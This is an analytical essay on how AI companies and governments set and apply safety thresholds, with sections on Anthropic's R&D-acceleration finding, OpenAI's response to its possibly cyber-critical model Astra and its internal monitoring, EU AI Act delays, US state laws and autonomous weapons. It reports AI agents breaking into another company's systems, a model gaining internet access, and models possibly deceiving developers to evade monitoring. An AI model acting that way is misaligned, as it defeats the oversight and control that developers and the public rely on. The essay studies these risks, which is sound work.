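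METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was progressing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). A threshold of 2 is nearly useless with a measurement that imprecise, because the same evidence fits a company well below it and one far above it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Readers can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster.

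Five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold.

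Letting a forecast trigger the requirement is one of the better features of the policy, because benchmarks show that progress has sped up only after researchers have built the faster-improving models. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast the company won't publish.

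Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. At this point, it plans to start ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour, test its models' inclinations systematically, keep its internal attackers ahead of its outside ones, and report on all this with at least one external reviewer. The policy of a year earlier would have required much stronger safeguards or a pause after an equivalent finding, unless Anthropic used its exception, but the company removed that requirement less than nine months before the finding.

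People who expected the company to weaken its promises as they came due can fairly cite this. Karnofsky's argument suggests another reading, in which Anthropic could declare the threshold met because doing so no longer had such serious consequences. If the declaration had still meant a long pause, staff might have kept finding reasons to put the figure at 1.97. There is no way to test this. Both readings imply that a company should not be the only judge of a threshold that could halt its own work.

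### OpenAI and the first model that might be "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, has had two main thresholds for each type of danger since a revision in April 2025. It requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

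OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, so its default was to halt further development until it had specified them. Congress chose a similar default for dangerous new medical devices in 1976. Such a default allows a company to leave a requirement undefined without leaving the public unprotected, provided the company honours the default.

Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was already planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a High risk. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the next threshold, Critical, for cyber capability, but it never said that Astra definitely had. A few weeks earlier, in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test.

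OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and postponed its largest planned run of that kind. It required stronger isolation for any work in which a model runs code, and cut higher-risk work off from the internet so that escaping would take more than one breach. Work involving Astra had to meet the strictest standard. By 18 August some of it did, but a significant amount was still paused, waiting for engineers to move it to the new systems.

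OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its own research. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of an important security boundary. They are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. From 7 August this applied whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

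This is reasonable evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI tied specific restrictions to the finding about Astra, accepted delays, and acted on a possibility without waiting for proof. But it defined the safeguards in a hurry, after the model existed and a serious incident had occurred. Its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and left out some research in which models used tools. Security engineers have used isolation, restricted internet access and continuous monitoring for decades, so a programmer in 2023 could have listed all three as safeguards for a model capable of hacking. OpenAI could have built more of them before it needed them, even if it could not yet have specified how strong they should be.

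It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully followed its default. It paused some training but continued smaller runs and evaluations. The framework may have allowed this, since OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was Critical and the smaller runs helped it test the new safeguards. A rule that applies to confirmed findings will often leave room for argument, because the evidence tends to stay uncertain for months. A company could avoid this by writing down in advance what it will do when a model may have crossed a threshold.

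### From thresholds to safety cases

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The company already had a separate document showing how it met new laws in California and the EU, but OpenAI (2026) had said in May that the older framework remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

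OpenAI's postponement of the large training run suggests what may replace the ordinary threshold, which lets a company continue until its tests show danger. OpenAI held the run back while it trained smaller models and gathered evidence that they behaved as intended. Under this approach, as in a safety case, the developer has to show that it is safe to continue. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI formally introduced safety cases, along with a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to public release.

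Requiring a safety case deals with part of the problem that Karnofsky described. If nobody can show whether a risk is low or high, a threshold may never take effect, but a developer without a good safety case must still wait. This requirement is also much stricter, since a developer may be unable to make the case for years. The quality of the argument and the choice of who judges it therefore matter a great deal.

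Anthropic's August Risk Report is an example of such an argument, although the company uses it to describe a risk, not to prove that it has met a standard. The part on misaligned models, which have aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that its monitoring would probably stop most of the harm if some models misbehaved in certain situations. The claims are worded as "low", "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", without a numerical probability like aviation's one in a billion. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and inclinations could change suddenly as they grow. Such a change would also be a problem for OpenAI's plan, because evidence from small training runs supports a large one only if the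 larger model behaves in much the same way.

Google DeepMind moved in the same direction earlier. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It places an alert threshold below each level to give the company time to prepare. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google began preparing a response. A revision in September 2025 called for the company to review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a critical level. It called for the same review before large-scale use by the company's own staff of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

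The separate alert lets the company act on an uncertain result without having to declare that a model is dangerous. Preparing a response is far less disruptive than pausing, so staff have less reason to explain the finding away. But Google could still justify relaxing its measures, because it has said they will protect society only if other developers take similar ones. Anthropic used nearly the same argument when it dropped its commitment to pause.

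### Pauses that no commitment required

Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like these. By December, two of them had paused some work. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August, then again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued in August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and had pointed to its 186-page Risk Report. Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays on 30 November.

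In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but now wants it to slow down. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The company has separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. It also restricted its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait two weeks before using each new frontier model to develop later ones.

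Anthropic had met the roadmap goal eight weeks earlier, but meeting a target can prove little. The company had become very good at finding ways around its weapons classifiers. Finding weaknesses is useful, but someone still has to fix them, and the company's classifiers against misuse in general still fell short.

The pauses are short, so Karnofsky's prediction may still hold if "significantly" means months or years. They also complicate the case for firm commitments, because Anthropic paused after withdrawing its promise to do so, and Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely to pause even when the promise was in place. Its leaders' judgement, public pressure and the year's incidents may all have mattered more than the policy's wording. But the company could recognise that its classifiers were inadequate partly because it had spent three years building and testing classifiers to meet its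 own rule.

Overall, the early commitments held up best where a company had described the safeguard in detail and could build it without stopping work. They failed when compliance would have required a long halt, because the company that would have had to stop could also change the rule. NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle had the same weakness. A few US states now require large developers to publish their frameworks, but companies can still revise them.

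A voluntary pause also leaves outsiders with little to hold the company to when it ends. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A reliability requirement would state in advance what the classifiers must block, how often, and who checks. Without one, Anthropic will judge its own progress in January, while its competitors continue to train their own models.

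## Laws and military rules that act before deployment

Putting reliability requirements into law is an obvious way to keep companies from judging their own progress. The European Union did this for a wide range of AI in 2024 with its AI Act, which gave the makers of many high-risk systems until 2 August 2026 to meet a set of duties, including one on accuracy and robustness. But legislators can also change a rule as its deadline approaches. Six days before this deadline, an amendment took effect that postponed those duties by 16 months.

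### What Article 15 requires

The Act's requirements depend on how the AI is used. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as filtering job applications, scoring credit and managing electricity supply. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI in those products is generally high-risk if an outside body must check the product before sale. A European version of the heart-drug agent would almost certainly be high-risk under Annex I.

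Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently for as long as it is in use. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must state in the instructions how accurate it is and which metric was used. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. It must also resist attackers who tamper with its training data or feed it misleading inputs. These requirements cover consistency, robustness and some kinds of misuse, but they don't require a system to detect when it is likely to be wrong.

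The article also contains no numbers. It has to cover both a program that marks exams and one that reads scans, and no single error rate would suit both. Article 9 leaves the level largely to the provider, who must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The maker of a refill agent could therefore set its own threshold at 99% agreement with physicians and pass. An official who thought this too lenient would have to argue that 99% wasn't appropriate for the purpose.

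The EU expects technical standards to settle most such arguments. Under a method it has used for products since 1985, legislators set the goal, and standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write the details. Authorities presume that a company complies with the law if it follows an approved standard. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show that it complies in another way. Even the standards might not set a maximum error rate, because many of them also have to work across very different uses.

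### How late the standards are

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It formally asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. Soon after legislators adopted the Act in 2024, the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that drafting was slower than participants had expected. The committees had trouble agreeing on which new standards to write and what each should cover.

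CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures that October to speed up work on the standards. One lets a standard skip its final vote if it passes the earlier one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2026 as the expected year for the first standards, at least eight months after the original deadline. The Commission must then check each standard against the Act before companies get the benefit of following that standard. In July 2026, more than 14 months after the deadline, the EU was still citing the late standards as a reason to postpone the law.

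### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the postponement binding law. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June, and the regulation took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to the law firm Garrigues.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now |
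|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The Commission had originally proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with the dates in the table's first two rows as the latest possible start, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Legislators kept only the dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and nobody can postpone it by working slowly on a standard. But the date can arrive before the standards are ready, as happened the first time.

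The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The duties don't apply to a system already on the market on the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. The European Union counts a whole type and model as on the market once a company has lawfully sold a single unit. A company that sells one copy of a diagnostic program in July 2028 could keep selling it unchanged indefinitely without meeting Article 15. Only systems meant for public authorities have a deadline to comply. Congress made a similar exception in 1976 for medical devices already on the market.

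Frequent updates should reduce the problem for AI, since a significant redesign ends the exemption. But providers would then have a reason to avoid major improvements or describe them as minor.

The same regulation shows that the EU can act quickly when people already agree on what counts as a failure and don't need a new technical standard to identify it. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A provider can break the ban unintentionally if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

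### Too early, or prepared too late

The EU arguably set duties before anyone knew how to measure compliance. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, points out that parts of the Act had no counterpart in existing international standards, so the standards committee couldn't just adapt an older text. The committee is also one of the largest and most diverse of its kind in Europe. Elsewhere, Smith describes heated disputes among its hundreds of experts over who could take part and how they should work, as they tried to meet the August 2026 deadline without producing poor standards.

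The other reading is that the date was reasonable but the preparation wasn't. The Commission waited two years after proposing the law before it formally requested standards, and then allowed less than two years to write them. At the pace of the committee that revised the aviation software standard DO-178, work that began in May 2023 would finish in January 2030. Smith also blames the standards bodies' limited resources. The European Union's second reason for the delay is that member states were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act, a problem that has little to do with how mature the technology is.

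Both readings are partly right. The late authorities are a failure of administration, but the late standards suggest that the EU put the steps in the wrong order, as it had with nanomaterials. It could have required providers to record errors and report them in a common format from the start, and let the date for proving an "appropriate" level depend on progress with the measures. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the new dates was to give companies standards before the duties apply.

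The Act's duties for general-purpose models offer a rough comparison. Since August 2025, as originally planned, developers of the most powerful models have had to evaluate them and report serious incidents, although the EU did not start enforcing these duties until a year later. The code of practice that explains them came out in July 2025, about two months late. It was easier to write because the drafters could describe a process for assessing risks without agreeing on how accurate a model must be.

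The fixed date had one benefit, since CEN and CENELEC probably wouldn't have adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 without it. But the Commission proposed the delay the following month, and standards committees may take the next deadline less seriously.

### Three state laws that require disclosure

Bills in California and New York came closer to requiring a level of safety before release. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban.

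The laws that survived require large developers to disclose things:

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

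California's law applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same revenue figure and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require an audit of these companies, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

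None of the three sets a failure rate, and their definition of an incident would exclude most reliability failures. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Critical incidents include theft of a model that leads to injury, loss of control that hurts someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A prescription-refill agent that poisoned one patient a week through ordinary mistakes would normally not appear in these reports. It is debatable whether the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face would qualify, since it didn't physically injure anyone.

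The laws are more useful for holding companies to their own frameworks. In California a company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any important change within 30 days and explain why it made it. The state can fine the company for breaking the version in force. Large developers must also give the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise rarely hear about. An annual audit could also check whether safeguards are running. Even a yearly test would have had a fair chance of finding the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers before the company did.

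The computing threshold is the weakest part of California's law, since it could miss a very capable model trained efficiently. The law partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting in 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws by replacing them with a federal rule that states may not exceed, but it had not done so for these three by early December 2026. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to curtail state AI laws, but an order can't repeal a state statute, and states kept passing AI laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing broad AI legislation, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though any bill will need the president's signature. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*,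 argues that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

Anthropic has changed its emphasis on federal pre-emption of state laws. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed "surgical" pre-emption, limited to the safety functions that a federal law covers and leaving child safety and consumer protection to the states. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also wanted the federal rules to be at least as strict as the state rules they replaced. By November, Amodei wanted a federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about frontier safety but would accept pre-emption on everyday matters such as content labels and child safety, nearly the reverse of Anthropic's June position.

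If Congress sets a floor, any state can add stricter requirements in response to new evidence, whereas a ceiling that turns out to be too lax stays in place until Congress changes it. The drawback of a floor is that a developer may face several sets of tests and reports, which will be harder for a small company than a large one.

### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose their own targets are the hardest case for any of these approaches. A mistake can kill people immediately, nobody can undo it, and the enemy is trying to cause mistakes. But delaying deployment may also lead to deaths if the weapon would have protected soldiers or spared civilians.

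The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack, contrary to a common belief. Its requirements are mostly procedural. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field.

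The January 2023 revision kept this structure. It added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise the reviewers. It also requires new testing when a system's behaviour changes, including through machine learning. Some defensive systems don't need the senior review, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, much as NASA's managers could waive their launch constraint on the shuttle.

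The directive sets no maximum rate of wrong attacks, and the Patriot air-defence system shows how hard it would be to choose one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. This gave the system millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very low error rate could cause deaths.

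Testing can't easily show that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 decisions. By the rule of three, that takes 30,000 realistic decisions without an error, and an enemy can make the results obsolete by changing its camouflage or tactics.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. But he argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve their reliability.

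Pentagon officials answered that they had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier shouldn't restrict the military's lawful uses of a product. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

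OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The contract language it published bars the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and cites the tests in Directive 3000.09. OpenAI therefore relied on the government's requirement, which the government can change or waive, while Anthropic wanted to set its own.

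The government has a reasonable point about authority. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and commanders know more about the alternatives to a weapon. But Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, and suppliers can normally decline to sell a product for a use they consider it unfit for. Neither argument establishes how reliable the weapon would have to be. No test result could have settled the dispute, because Anthropic didn't name a level of reliability at which it would agree and the directive doesn't contain one.

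The parties could have narrowed the dispute by agreeing on what to count, such as attacks on the wrong target and failures to stop when ordered, and on an independent body to run the trials. They could also have left the final reliability level to elected officials, who would have had to defend a number in public. The current rules let officials approve a weapon without stating how many mistakes they expect.

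### The UN decision

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2013. On 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, they agreed to start writing some. "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

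The treaty under which they met, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has one notable success at acting early. In 1995 its members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. That ban was comparatively easy to write because it depends on a weapon's purpose, so nobody has to measure an error rate. Negotiators could similarly ban autonomous weapons that target people, as the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed. For the weapons that remain lawful, they would face the same questions as the Pentagon about what to measure and what level to require. Armies would also have to reveal enough about their tests for others to trust the results, and they have strong reasons not to.

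### Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies published proposals within hours of each other. Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Under the plan, developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

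Sorting the two plans by the parts of a requirement shows how much their authors have left open:

| Part | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks | Perplexity and other tests of ability; then how well people can monitor the model |
| Process | Risk assessment from the start of training or internal use; outside evaluators with employee-like access | The developer shows that its safeguards work |
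| Level | Safety and security that match the model's abilities | "Sufficient" safeguards |
| Trigger | Capability thresholds, and a waiting period after each new model | Capability thresholds, with the first not yet specified |
| Who can stop the work | A government agency | Nobody named |

The last row probably shows the most important difference. Parekh describes Amodei's version as close to a licence to train, because an agency could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on the limits among themselves under OpenAI's plan. Downes, who writes about technology and education, thinks this amounts to having no limits. That may be too harsh, since shared limits would at least weaken the excuse that a careful company can't pause alone. But OpenAI's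 plan has no enforcer, which is also the weakness of the companies' own frameworks.

Perplexity, the measure OpenAI chose, describes how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and counts words in the same way. However, developers can make a model much better at carrying out tasks, for instance by letting it reason for longer, without improving its perplexity. A threshold based on perplexity alone would not capture that progress, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests as well.

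A score for a model's ability does not show whether its safeguards are adequate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first safety check to cover how well people can monitor a model but has not specified what a developer must show to pass.

Amodei's speed limit is much more definite. A company would have to wait a fixed time before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company that needs 60 days to build each model with the help of the previous one would build about six a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait would reduce that only slightly, to about five, while a 60-day wait would reduce it to three and a 90-day wait to between two and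 three.

An inspector could use a company's logs to check that it had observed a waiting period, without anyone having to agree on how dangerous the model is. That avoids the trouble Anthropic had in deciding whether its progress had doubled. But a waiting period doesn't require the company to learn anything, so it would work better with a list of tests to finish before the period ends. Legislators would also have to define "use", since an engineer who asks the new model to fix one bug in the training software is already using it to build the next model.

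Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what pacing AI would mean in practice. Leicht expects governments to attempt it soon anyway, probably after more incidents, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has designed a better one by then. The EU's experience also supports preparing early. A legislature can pass a duty in a year or two, but working out how to test compliance takes longer, and that work can start before the law exists.

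Both proposals are about catastrophe, so they would again not cover a refill agent that makes everyday mistakes. Amodei's principles affect such an agent mainly through liability. He wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even when they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but doubts that it is enough alone. Liability may have to be the main safeguard against an agent that gets one dose in a thousand wrong, because neither proposal includes a standard a court could use to judge whether that error rate is acceptable.
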